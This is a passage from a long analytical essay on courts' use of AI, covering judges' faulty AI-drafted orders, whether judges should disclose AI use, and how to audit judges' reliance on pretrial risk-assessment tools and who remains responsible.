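The judges chose other remedies. Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft opinion and a printout of each cited case, while Neals has banned AI drafting by clerks and interns and added several levels of review, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Reviewers can use the printouts to catch invented cases, whether a chatbot or a clerk produced them. To catch invented declarations, they must also check the case file, and the printouts can't reveal what Williams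 calls errors of omission, such as a missing precedent.

Neals's ban also has a weakness, since the intern's school already had a ban and it did not prevent the incident. Bloomberg Government reports that other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology. The incident gives their view some support. A court can log staff use of an approved tool, whereas a ban gives staff a reason to use a private account.

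Wingate removed the flawed order from the record, explaining that leaving it there would be confusing. Removing it helps keep readers from relying on it, but also makes the mistake harder to study. Marking the order as withdrawn and keeping it available would have served both purposes.

The federal courts have not yet adopted a general rule. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described how the judiciary was evaluating and addressing AI. Its interim guidance, issued in July 2025, asks users to consider whether to disclose AI use but doesn't require disclosure. In a Senate speech, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley urged every federal judge and the judiciary's governing bodies to develop formal measures.

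A year later, a separate project to write AI rules was close to being shelved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were moving in that direction amid disagreement over how to define AI and concern about the burden on litigators. The concern about litigators suggests the project dealt mainly with what lawyers bring to court, so reviving it might not lead to a rule requiring judges to record their own use of AI.

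### Should judges have to tell the parties?

The best argument for disclosure is that the parties are well placed to find mistakes. They know the case, and the losing side has a strong reason to read the judgment closely. If the homeowner knew that AI had summarized the expert reports, the homeowner's lawyer would know to check the judgment's summary against the originals. An administrator reading a log months later is unlikely to notice that the summary left out one expert's doubt.

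Disclosure also lets a party challenge a judge's use of generative AI, for instance because the judge put confidential medical records into a public chatbot. The party could not learn this from the text of the judgment.

The first objection is that disclosure will lead to pointless appeals. Suppose, for illustration, that a court's judges use AI in 300 judgments a year, and that in six of them the AI introduces an error that could change the result. If all 300 include the sentence "The court used AI in preparing this judgment", the losing parties in the other 294 cases may also suspect such an error. Some will appeal, and the appeal court will have less time for the six cases that contain one.

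The risk of pointless appeals is a better argument against vague notices than against disclosure. A losing party would find almost nothing to appeal in the notice "AI corrected the grammar." If the notice is "AI summarized the expert reports, and the judge checked the summary against the originals," the lawyer knows where to look, and the judge has committed to a specific statement about what they did. An appeal court can also reduce pointless appeals by requiring the party to identify an actual error, not just the use of AI.

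The second objection is that disclosure exposes how judges think before they decide. A judge in the roof case might ask a chatbot for the strongest arguments against the homeowner to test a provisional view in the homeowner's favor. That question looks biased out of context. Judges who expect the parties to read their questions may stop testing their views this way, or may do it on a private account. Courts don't normally publish judges' conversations with their clerks, and the English rule on preparatory work extends similar protection to AI.

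The comparison with clerks is limited because a judge can choose and train a clerk, and can later ask the clerk why a summary left something out. A chatbot's later explanation of its own summary may be no more reliable than the summary. The objection is still a good reason not to publish every question the judge asked and every answer the chatbot gave. It is a weaker reason to leave out a sentence in the judgment saying what the chatbot was used for and how its output was checked.

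The effect of disclosure on public trust is less clear. Some people will probably have less confidence in a judgment if they know that software helped to write it. But hiding the use is also risky, because the public may learn about it after errors are found in a ruling, as it did with Wingate and Neals. Disclosure would also be less damaging to any one judge if all judges had to do it. Where it is optional, as in Brazil, a judge who discloses may look more dependent on AI than a colleague who uses it just as much and doesn't mention it.

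Colombia's and Brazil's rules would work better together than separately. The judgment could name any AI task that affected how the court treated the facts or the law, but not spelling or formatting. The court's system could keep a confidential log of the questions and answers until the time for an appeal had passed. If a party then identified a specific error, the appeal judges could read the relevant part of the log without giving the parties all of it. The log would still not cover private chatbots, so courts would also have to provide approved tools good enough that judges and their staff had little reason to use others.

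## How a record of reliance can be audited

A list of recommendations and decisions may not show whether a judge studied the files or copied the tool. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 bail cases. Judge A studies every file and reaches the tool's answer in 800 cases. Judge B copies the recommendation out of habit unless the charge is violent, which happens in 200 cases. The list shows 800 agreements and 200 departures for each judge. Written reasons for the departures may not help much either, because Judge B's "serious violent charge" can look as good as anything Judge A writes.

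To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know more about each decision, or know what the judge would have done without the tool.

### What to record

A useful record lets someone else reconstruct what the judge saw, when they saw it and what they did next. Seven fields would cover most of this:

| Field | What an auditor can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Which formula and cut-offs produced the output, and whether agreement changed after an update |
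| Inputs | Whether the tool had the right facts about the defendant |
| Output | The score, the recommendation and how the page presented them |
| Time shown | Whether the judge saw the output before deciding |
| Provisional view | What the judge intended to do before seeing the output |
| Final decision | Whether the judge agreed, departed or changed course |
| Reasons | Which facts the judge relied on, for comparison with the file |

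Software can fill in most of the record. The judge has to write only the provisional view and the reasons, and these two fields come closest to showing how the tool affected the decision.

The record should include the layout of the tool's output because layout can affect how judges respond. The behavioral design organization ideas42 (2021) reports that redesigning New York City's assessment report can increase use of its recommendation. If judges agreed with the recommendations more often after a redesign, an auditor without copies of both layouts might wrongly conclude that the judges had changed their minds about the tool.

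Recording what the lawyers asked for would also help. In New York, the judge, the prosecution and the defense all receive the tool's results, so a judge who never looks at the recommendation may still hear it in a lawyer's argument.

### Counting how often each judge agrees

The easiest audit is to count how often each judge follows the tool. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict the rate, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained.

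A spread that wide suggests that a defendant's chance of release depends heavily on the judge, but it doesn't show which judges are using the tool well. The count can also mislead if judges hear different kinds of cases, because agreement with the tool can vary by charge. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. When the tool recommended release without conditions, judges granted it in 83% of misdemeanor cases but only 30% of violent felony cases.

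Suppose two New York judges follow those rates exactly. If 90% of the first judge's cases are misdemeanors and the rest are violent felonies, that judge will agree with about 78% of release recommendations. If the second judge's cases are split evenly between the two charges, that judge will agree with about 57%. The second judge will look much more skeptical of the tool, although both would treat any given defendant alike. An auditor should therefore compare rates within each type of charge, or compare judges who receive their cases at random.

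As with Virginia's guidelines, even a fair comparison can't show that the recommendation influenced a judge. Goh and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether New York's judges considered the tool at all. Their study also leaves out one of the tool's three recommendations, "consider all options", because no decision could depart from it.

### Direction and race

An auditor should count stricter and more lenient departures from the recommendations separately, because a judge who departs only to be stricter affects defendants differently from one who departs equally in both directions. In New York's violent felony cases, judges followed 30% of recommendations to release without conditions but 96% of recommendations against it. Judges appear to give the recommendation weight only when it is against release without conditions, though they may just dislike releasing people charged with violence,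 whatever the tool recommends.

The pattern was different in a large mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges. The judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Because the tool recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, the judges were stricter than the tool in roughly 10% of all cases and more lenient in roughly 9%. An auditor who reported only the rejection rates for each recommendation, or only the shares of all cases, would give a distorted picture.

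Auditors need to examine race in the same way. New York's tool recommended release for nearly identical shares of Black, Hispanic and white people. But in violent felony cases where it recommended release, judges released 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants without conditions. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for differences in charges, criminal history, housing and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9.

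Which figure matters more depends on whether those factors were good reasons to depart from the recommendation. The tool had already counted criminal history and unstable housing when it recommended release, and the researchers argue that judges gave them too much extra weight. If the researchers are right, part of the 8 points the adjustment removed also reflects a problem with the decisions. The remaining 9 points don't prove deliberate discrimination, because the data lacked details such as the exact charge. Recorded reasons would let an auditor check whether judges cited a missing address against Black defendants more often than against white defendants in the same position.

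### Reasons that repeat

Software can search thousands of explanations for repeated wording. If "flight risk" is the entire explanation in 150 of a judge's 200 departures, an auditor has grounds to read some of those files. Repetition alone proves little, since similar cases deserve similar reasons and judges may reuse accurate wording.

An auditor can test a judge's stated reason by checking whether it fits the judge's other decisions. Suppose a judge cites "no stable address" when rejecting 40 recommendations to release, but accepts the recommendation to release 60 similar people who also have no stable address. The stated reason can't be the full explanation. To find this pattern, the auditor needs the inputs from all 100 cases, including the 60 in which the judge followed the recommendation, which would go unexplained if judges only had to give reasons for departing from one.

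*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* offers auditors a way to choose which case files to read. The researchers used 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, to build sets of small decision trees that imitated each of 21 magistrates. A tree might sort cases by the defendant's age, then by pending cases, then by earlier warrants. The researchers picked out the decisions that none of a magistrate's good trees could reproduce, which made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's cases. They read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and found an ordinary explanation for each one: an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that wasn't in the database.

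The study didn't measure reliance on a tool, but a court could use the same method on departures. An odd decision isn't necessarily a bad one, since the odd decisions in Texas mostly exposed gaps in the record. Poor decisions that follow a consistent pattern are harder to catch. A very small tree would fit Judge B's habit of copying the tool except in violent cases, but it would also fit the decisions of a careful judge who consistently applies a sensible rule.

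### Why outcomes are missing

An auditor cannot reliably settle the matter by checking what defendants did next, because nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved if released, and even a few missing outcomes can change the result.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 (20%) commit misconduct by missing a court date or being arrested again. The tool would also have released 80 people, 70 whom the judge released and 10 whom the judge detained. Of those 70, 12 committed misconduct. If none of the other 10 would have done so, the tool's rate would have been 12 out of 80, or 15%. If all 10 would have, it would have been 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. The judge's rate could therefore be better or worse than the tool's.

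Angelova and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Using only the best and worst possible outcomes for detained people, they could say that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

An auditor also can't safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained someone over a threat to a witness that wasn't in the tool's data. Outcomes after departures are not enough to judge those departures either. In the same city, people whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than people released in line with it. The tool had already rated the first group as higher risk, so a difference of that kind would appear even if every departure had been wise.

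### Judges who do better than the tool

The researchers could estimate misconduct rates despite the missing outcomes because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain score, so the misconduct rate in their cases approximated the rate if everyone in that group were released. For groups in which no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a 100% release rate. For example, if judges who released 80% of a group saw 14% misconduct and those who released 90% saw 15%, the estimate for the whole group would be 16%.

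They then compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, which is fairer to lenient judges. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, but that reflects how much risk the judge chooses to accept, which is separate from skill at judging who is risky.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

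An auditor could not have told the more skilled judges from the less skilled by their agreement rates, because both groups departed from the tool's recommendations about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less skilled gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

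The researchers could investigate this because judges in the city usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The report contained nearly everything the judge knew, so the researchers could code facts that the tool did not use, including officers' notes on aggravating circumstances. A court that records only the tool's inputs would lose the information that distinguished the best judges from the others.

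### One case, two decisions

Judges A and B are easier to tell apart if each records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation and a final decision after. Suppose each judge disagrees with the tool in 300 of 1,000 cases at first and in 200 at the end. Each has changed 100 decisions to match the tool, or 33% of the initial disagreements.

The only options are release and detention, so when the judge and the tool disagree, one of them is right. We assume for now that an auditor can tell which one, and that the tool is right in half of the 300 disagreements.

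| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to match the tool when it was right | 90 of 150 (60%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| Changed to match the tool when it was wrong | 10 of 150 (7%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| Final agreements out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Right decisions among the 300, before the tool | 150 | 150 |
| Right decisions among the 300, after the tool | 230 | 150 |

Judge A changes decisions to follow the tool mostly when it is right, and gets 80 more cases right as a result. Judge B does so equally often whether the tool is right or wrong, so the 50 corrections and 50 new mistakes cancel out. Both judges have the same final agreement rate and the same overall rate of changed decisions, so an audit can tell them apart only by splitting the changes by whether the tool was right.

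The example assumes that neither judge changes a decision that already matched the tool's recommendation. A real audit should count those changes too. It can't detect errors that the judge and the tool share from the start, because the judge's decision doesn't change in those cases.

Asking for a provisional view may also alter the decision. A judge who has already written "detain" might be less open to the tool's recommendation than one who is still undecided, which would reduce anchoring on the tool but could also reduce useful corrections. The extra step also takes time in hearings that may last only a few minutes. A court could limit this burden by requiring provisional views in a randomly chosen tenth of cases.

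### What "right" can mean in law

The hardest part of that example is deciding when the recommendation was right. There are at least three standards for this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same case.

The narrowest standard is whether the facts were right. An auditor can check the tool's inputs against court records without waiting to see what the defendant does. A judge who repeatedly accepts recommendations based on visible errors probably isn't checking them. However, this standard covers only errors of fact, not whether the recommendation suited a defendant whose record was accurate.

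A second standard is whether the prediction came true, which works better for a large group than for one person. Among people released in New York after the tool recommended release, 90% attended every court date. The missed dates among the other 10% don't show that the recommendation was wrong in their cases, since a 90% chance of attending implies that about one in ten people won't.

The third standard is whether the decision was lawful and well reasoned. This standard can conflict with the second. New York judges may set bail only to secure a defendant's return to court, so a judge who detains someone because they seem dangerous has applied the wrong test, even if the person is dangerous. The statute also lists factors that judges must consider, and some of these may have no measurable connection with returning to court. A judge can therefore have a legal reason to consider something that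 doesn't improve the prediction. The difficulty is greater in sentencing, because judges may also pursue aims that a risk score doesn't measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem.

For this third standard, a court could ask experienced judges to review a sample of files without seeing the tool's output. Their answers would be an imperfect benchmark. In Harris County, different magistrates reached the same result in similar cases only about 55% of the time, while a single magistrate did so 76% of the time. Reviewers who disagree that often can identify a clearly unreasonable decision, but they can't reliably sort 300 disagreements into right and wrong.

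### Withholding the tool at random

Courts can also measure a tool's influence without asking judges to explain their decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky adopted in 2013, by randomly withholding it from half of first bail hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. In the other half, the commissioner deciding the case and the lawyers on both sides could see the scores and a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

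Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. A 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts behind these percentages:

| | Tool withheld | Tool shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Decisions to impose cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

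Showing the tool raised the share of decisions that matched its recommendation from about 70% (left-hand column) to about three-quarters (right-hand column), an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the tool guided all of the matching decisions, though most would have matched anyway. The increase is a net figure, so a few decisions may also have moved away from the recommendation, and it includes any influence through the lawyers' arguments.

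The share of people given cash bail hardly changed, but the tool seems to have changed who received it. A court that tracked only its total use of bail would have missed this.

Random assignment also helps with missing outcomes. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants contain the same unknown number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If commissioners with the tool give signature bonds to 600 people who then behave well, and commissioners without it give them to 580 such people, then 20 fewer people in the group with the tool must have received cash bail unnecessarily. An auditor can calculate this difference even though the total number of unnecessary bail decisions remains unknown.

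Using this method, the researchers found no significant improvement in decisions when commissioners had the tool. Following the tool's recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving commissioners to decide. Their measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond, even if bail wouldn't have prevented it.

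The complete trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new criminal activity, 45% received signature bonds with the tool, compared with 58% without it. But 28% of all defendants with the tool had new criminal activity, compared with 27% without it, and neither days in jail nor measures of racial fairness changed significantly. The researchers suspect that the scores distinguished poorly between high and low risks in Dane County. They also estimate that bail decisions could change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, which would leave even an excellent tool little to improve.

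These results make it hard to treat agreement with the tool as a sign of good judging. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better decisions if they had departed from the recommendations less often, but following the tool more closely in Dane County would have made decisions worse. Anwar and colleagues found that judges with high rates of agreement released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates, with no difference in reoffending among the defendants assigned to each group. This is a good reason for the judges in their study to follow release recommendations more often, but a court elsewhere would need its own evidence before setting a target for agreement.

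Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research so far that risk tools have had modest effects and that judges don't appear to rely on them too much. Their review doesn't cover generated drafts, which may be harder to resist when a judge is short of time. Courts could test this by randomly withholding AI summaries in some cases and comparing the results, provided the judges without a summary had time to read the file.

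### Who should do the audit

Court administrators already hold the records and can quickly correct a faulty form or a broken data feed. But they may also influence a judge's assignments or career, as China's court leaders can when they receive an alert about an unusual draft. Appeal courts have less of this conflict, but they see only appealed cases, one at a time. An appeal court could find an unexplained departure in one of Judge B's cases without noticing the 800 agreements.

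Outside researchers are better placed to find patterns. In Dane County, a local justice council worked with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, so neither the judges nor the tool's supplier had to evaluate themselves. Such work can be slow. The county decided to introduce the tool in 2017, and the summary of the final report is dated January 2024. In the meantime, a court would need simpler yearly checks, especially for software that changes every few months.

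Researchers also depend on the data they are given. In New York, the agency that runs the assessment supplied data without names and grouped charges into broad categories to make individuals harder to identify. As a result, the researchers could not compare people charged with exactly the same offense. Letting approved researchers use the full records in a secure facility would preserve more detail.

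Defendants can catch errors that no statistician would notice, such as someone else's arrest listed as theirs. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithms in fields including employment, housing and criminal justice. Among cases with a final result, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they obtained at least some evidence about how the system had behaved, and in 1 of 11 when they obtained none. Stewart coded the cases alone and warns that people with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the benefit of obtaining it.

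Stewart's proposed remedy, which would suit a reliance record well, would let affected people change one input and see whether the result changed, without learning the formula. Eric Loomis, for example, could have tested whether a different number of arrests would have lowered his risk scores. The court would have to keep the version of the tool that produced the original score, which is another reason for the record to identify that version.

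### Gaming the record

Judges who know what auditors count can adjust what they write. If departures from the recommendation attract questions, a judge can agree with it more often. If decisions changed after seeing the recommendation attract questions instead, the judge can guess the recommendation beforehand and enter it as the provisional view, which isn't difficult when the tool is a checklist of a dozen questions. A judge who wants to appear thorough can leave the screen open without reading it.

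Varied wording in written reasons no longer shows that a judge thought about each case, because a chatbot can produce 200 differently worded explanations in a few minutes. Auditors can still ask for a specific fact and check it against the case file. A judge who invents a reason such as "The defendant starts a residential treatment program on Monday" is more likely to be caught than one who writes "after careful consideration of all the circumstances".

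Random withholding is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on what the judge reports. To manipulate it, a judge would have to change actual decisions, in the right direction, depending on whether the tool was visible. Random checks of complete files also help, since a judge can't know which entries someone will compare with the evidence. Neither method will catch everything, but judges have less incentive to cheat if no single number determines their pay, promotion or reputation.

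### Does ranking judges threaten their independence?

Judges have good reason to worry about newspapers listing those who most often reject the tool's advice, because the easiest way to get off such a list is to accept more of the advice. A judge facing re-election may do that even for a defendant who should be an exception. The American Constitution Society brief discusses how citizens and policymakers can align judges' incentives with the aims of reform. Such an incentive may feel to the judge like pressure to decide a particular case one way.

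The usual reply is that independence protects judges from interference with their decisions, not from public knowledge of them. Courts sit in public, and anyone could count a judge's bail decisions by attending enough hearings. Dobbie and Yang (2019) propose giving judges and the public more information about judges' performance, starting with pilot projects. Some governments may collect the necessary data anyway. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 75* (2025) would have the state's justice department collect the name of the court official assigned to each criminal case, along with the prosecutor's name and the charge.

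The reply works for facts such as how often a judge grants release, but less well for rankings of skill, which are often too imprecise to be fair. The judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues heard an average of about 610 cases each, of which about 500 ended in release. With misconduct at around 16%, chance alone could move a typical judge's misconduct rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction. That is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the tool, and it leaves out the uncertainty about people who stayed in jail. Angelova and colleagues consider most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify who performed well, although they can estimate the share of good performers overall.

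Publishing only group averages avoids this unfairness but can hide problems. Virginia's statistics by circuit don't show which judges leave out their reasons, and New York's figures by borough could hide both a Judge A and a Judge B. One compromise is to give each judge their own results privately, with margins of error and a comparison with colleagues who hear similar cases. Outside researchers could receive the same data with code numbers instead of names, as in the Harris County study, and publish the overall pattern. Private feedback might also do more good than a ranking, because a judge can look into an unexpected result without having to defend it in public.

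Confidentiality is harder to justify when a judge doesn't fill in the record. An auditor can check whether the provisional view and the reasons are there, with no sampling error and no need to reassess the decision. A court could publish the number of missing entries for each named judge without telling judges how to decide cases.

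## Whether the judge remains responsible

An audit may show that a judge almost never questioned a tool, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the decisions. Courts in Wisconsin, China and England hold the judge responsible. American policymakers take a similar approach across government. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds human review in both the White House's national policy framework for AI and new state legislation, and argues that the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny.

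A judge is fully responsible for a decision only if they control it, can explain it and bear the consequences when it is wrong. Requiring judges to consider an AI recommendation and record how they used it affects each condition differently.

### The case for the duties

The simplest argument that the judge remains responsible is that the judge signs the order. A defendant who thinks a sentence is wrong knows who imposed it, and a judge who had to consider the recommendation can't later claim not to have seen it. Written reasons also give an appeal court something to test, as in *C.W.* Both arguments hold even if the rules don't change how judges think, because an appeal court can reverse a badly reasoned order whatever led the judge to it.

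The third argument is that judges who expect to explain a decision will think harder before making it. Researchers have tested this psychological claim for decades, though mostly on people who aren't judges.

### Control: free to refuse, but short of time

Judges do use their freedom to reject scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large US criminal courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. Many described overriding scores in both directions. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, rejected a recommendation of maximum conditions or electronic monitoring for a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 grams of crack, because the high score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain someone with a low score because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine,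 which the tool didn't count.

A judge also needs time to find grounds for disagreeing. Court staff and lawyers most often estimated that a hearing lasts five minutes, and one judge receives the reports "as the case is being called". Another, Judge Brown, said that he looks for the reason behind a high score to see whether he agrees with it. But when he is in a hurry, he reads only the score.

A judge who must consider the score gets no extra time to do so, which leaves less of the five minutes for the rest of the file. The judge's legal control is secure, but practical control therefore depends on caseloads, which a recording rule can't reduce and may slightly worsen.

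### Explanation: when having to explain helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

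*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) helps explain why the details of accountability matter. In the experiment, 325 people gave their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some were promised anonymity. The rest were told to expect to justify their opinions to another participant, whom they knew to be liberal, knew to be conservative, or whose views they didn't know. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position.

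The researchers then scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who contrasted disgust at certain crimes with the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3.

The results supported all three of the researchers' predictions:

- People who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them.
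- People who didn't know the audience's views, and hadn't yet committed themselves, thought in more complex and self-critical ways.
- People who had already committed themselves put most of their effort into defending their position.

A rule that requires reasons for departures is well timed, because judges know about it before they decide. But they can also tell what their audience wants. For example, a legislature that recommends release and asks for an explanation only if the judge refuses makes its preference clear. If the laboratory results carry over to courts, such a rule will produce more conformity than careful thought. The risk is greatest with China's deviation alerts, because the audience is the judge's own superiors. Virginia's sentencing commission is a better audience, because it also reads the explanations when deciding whether to change a recommended range.

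An appeal court probably comes closest to the ideal. It knows the law, trial judges have reason to respect it, and they often can't predict what a particular panel will think. But it reviews few bail decisions.

The value of a written explanation as evidence also depends on when the judge writes it. In both *C.W.* and *Loomis*, the trial judge was explaining a decision already made. Tetlock calls the defensive reasoning that often follows a commitment "post-decisional bolstering". Reasons written at that stage can still show whether a decision was lawful, but they are poor evidence of how the judge reached it.

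Job insecurity may make the problem worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. An elected judge who has to defend an unpopular ruling is in a similar position.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish between answering for how one decides and answering for the result. In most laboratory studies, people do better when they answer for how they decide. For example, their probability estimates are more accurate, and they are less likely to keep investing in a failing project. But experimenters usually didn't tell participants what counted as a good procedure, so participants had to work out what they could defend. In a workplace with a well-known standard, people may copy accepted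 practice instead. If every judge in a courthouse knows that "flight risk" is an acceptable reason, judges can meet a duty to give reasons by writing only those two words.

Judges already answer for some results, because newspapers report on releases that go wrong. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, suggests that accountability for process and accountability for results can complement each other. That would support giving judges regular figures on everyone they release, so that they don't learn only from the worst cases.

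Accountability can change either what people say they think or how they actually think, according to a chapter on intelligence analysts published by the National Academies, but a court file contains only what the judge said. In most of the hearings that Esthappan observed, the judge began by announcing that the day's decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When judges rejected a score, they habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a perfunctory comment on the case. A judge could satisfy a duty to consider AI recommendations with those two phrases while explaining almost nothing about the defendant.

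### Consequences: a shield for the judge, or a scapegoat

One worry is that judges will use the tool to avoid blame for their own decisions. The opposite worry is that they will be blamed for the tool's failures.

In Esthappan's study, Judge Hall admitted to sometimes citing the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Judges in one county described a local "newspaper rule", which meant not wanting to appear in tomorrow's paper because of today's decision. Judges face political trouble if they release someone against the tool's advice and that person is rearrested, but they face none for being harsher than the score suggests.

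Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to legitimize punitive decisions. Judge Hall's example seems to conflict with this, since he used a score to resist a victim who wanted the defendant locked up. Both can be true if harsh decisions are already politically safe. A judge then hardly needs a score to defend detention, but a low score helps protect a judge who releases a defendant, much as Albright found that a recommendation to release reduces blame. A high score makes release riskier for the judge. The effect on leniency would therefore depend largely on how often a tool recommends release. However, Esthappan relied on judges' own accounts in interviews and didn't measure how scores changed their decisions.

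*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They believed there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the pipe had caused trouble for weeks and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

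Kentucky's judges also heard only the defendant's risk level, not the score. If a defendant at the top of the moderate range was released and committed a serious crime, a newspaper would be more likely to name the judge than the officials who had decided to leave out the score. A record that the judge had considered the risk level would make the judge even easier to blame.

But the comparison with bail is limited. The operators had no other gauge, while a judge can ignore the risk level and decide based on the rest of the file. The judges in Esthappan's study also seem to have avoided blame more than they took it on.

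Elish's idea applies better to AI summaries. The English guidance still requires judges to read the underlying documents. Suppose a court's managers assume that summaries save each judge ten hours a week, and assign ten hours of extra cases. Judges will then fall behind unless they break the rule by relying on the summaries. If a summary leaves out an important fact, a judge who relied on it will take the blame for a shortcut that the workload made almost unavoidable. A record of AI use would protect the judge only if it also included the caseload.

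### Do oversight rules excuse bad tools?

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect of them. The second is that, by promising a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make faulty tools seem acceptable without correcting them. The agency and the vendor can then blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

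Green criticizes *Loomis*, among other decisions. *Loomis* required that judges be warned about COMPAS's problems, but the warnings gave them no means of correcting those problems.

Judges catch some errors, such as the "pending" charge in Mercedes's case, which the judge could find by comparing the record with a definition. But a judge can't tell from a single file that a tool gives pending charges too much weight, because detecting that fault requires data on thousands of defendants.

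Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, which scored between 64% and 73% on the paired comparison used for Virginia's risk tool. Guessing would score 50%. Very few studies check whether about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% actually reoffend. Without that check, a judge can't know whether a stated risk is accurate, however carefully he or she considers it.

Another reply is that removing the tool doesn't remove errors, because judges also make mistakes when they decide alone. This is a good argument for comparing judges with and without a tool, but it doesn't show that human oversight makes a faulty tool safe.

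The best reply to Green's objection is that judges' recorded reasons can expose a bad tool if someone studies them. If 40 judges independently wrote that a tool overstated the risk from old convictions, the tool's owner would have good reason to test that factor. The objection is hard to answer in courts where nobody collects the reasons.

### Why agreement can be the cheaper choice

Requiring a record only when the judge departs from the tool's recommendation can also weaken the judge's control, because exercising it then takes extra work. Suppose a judge hears 100 bail cases and privately disagrees with the tool in 30. All burdens in this example are measured in minutes of extra work that the judge would accept.

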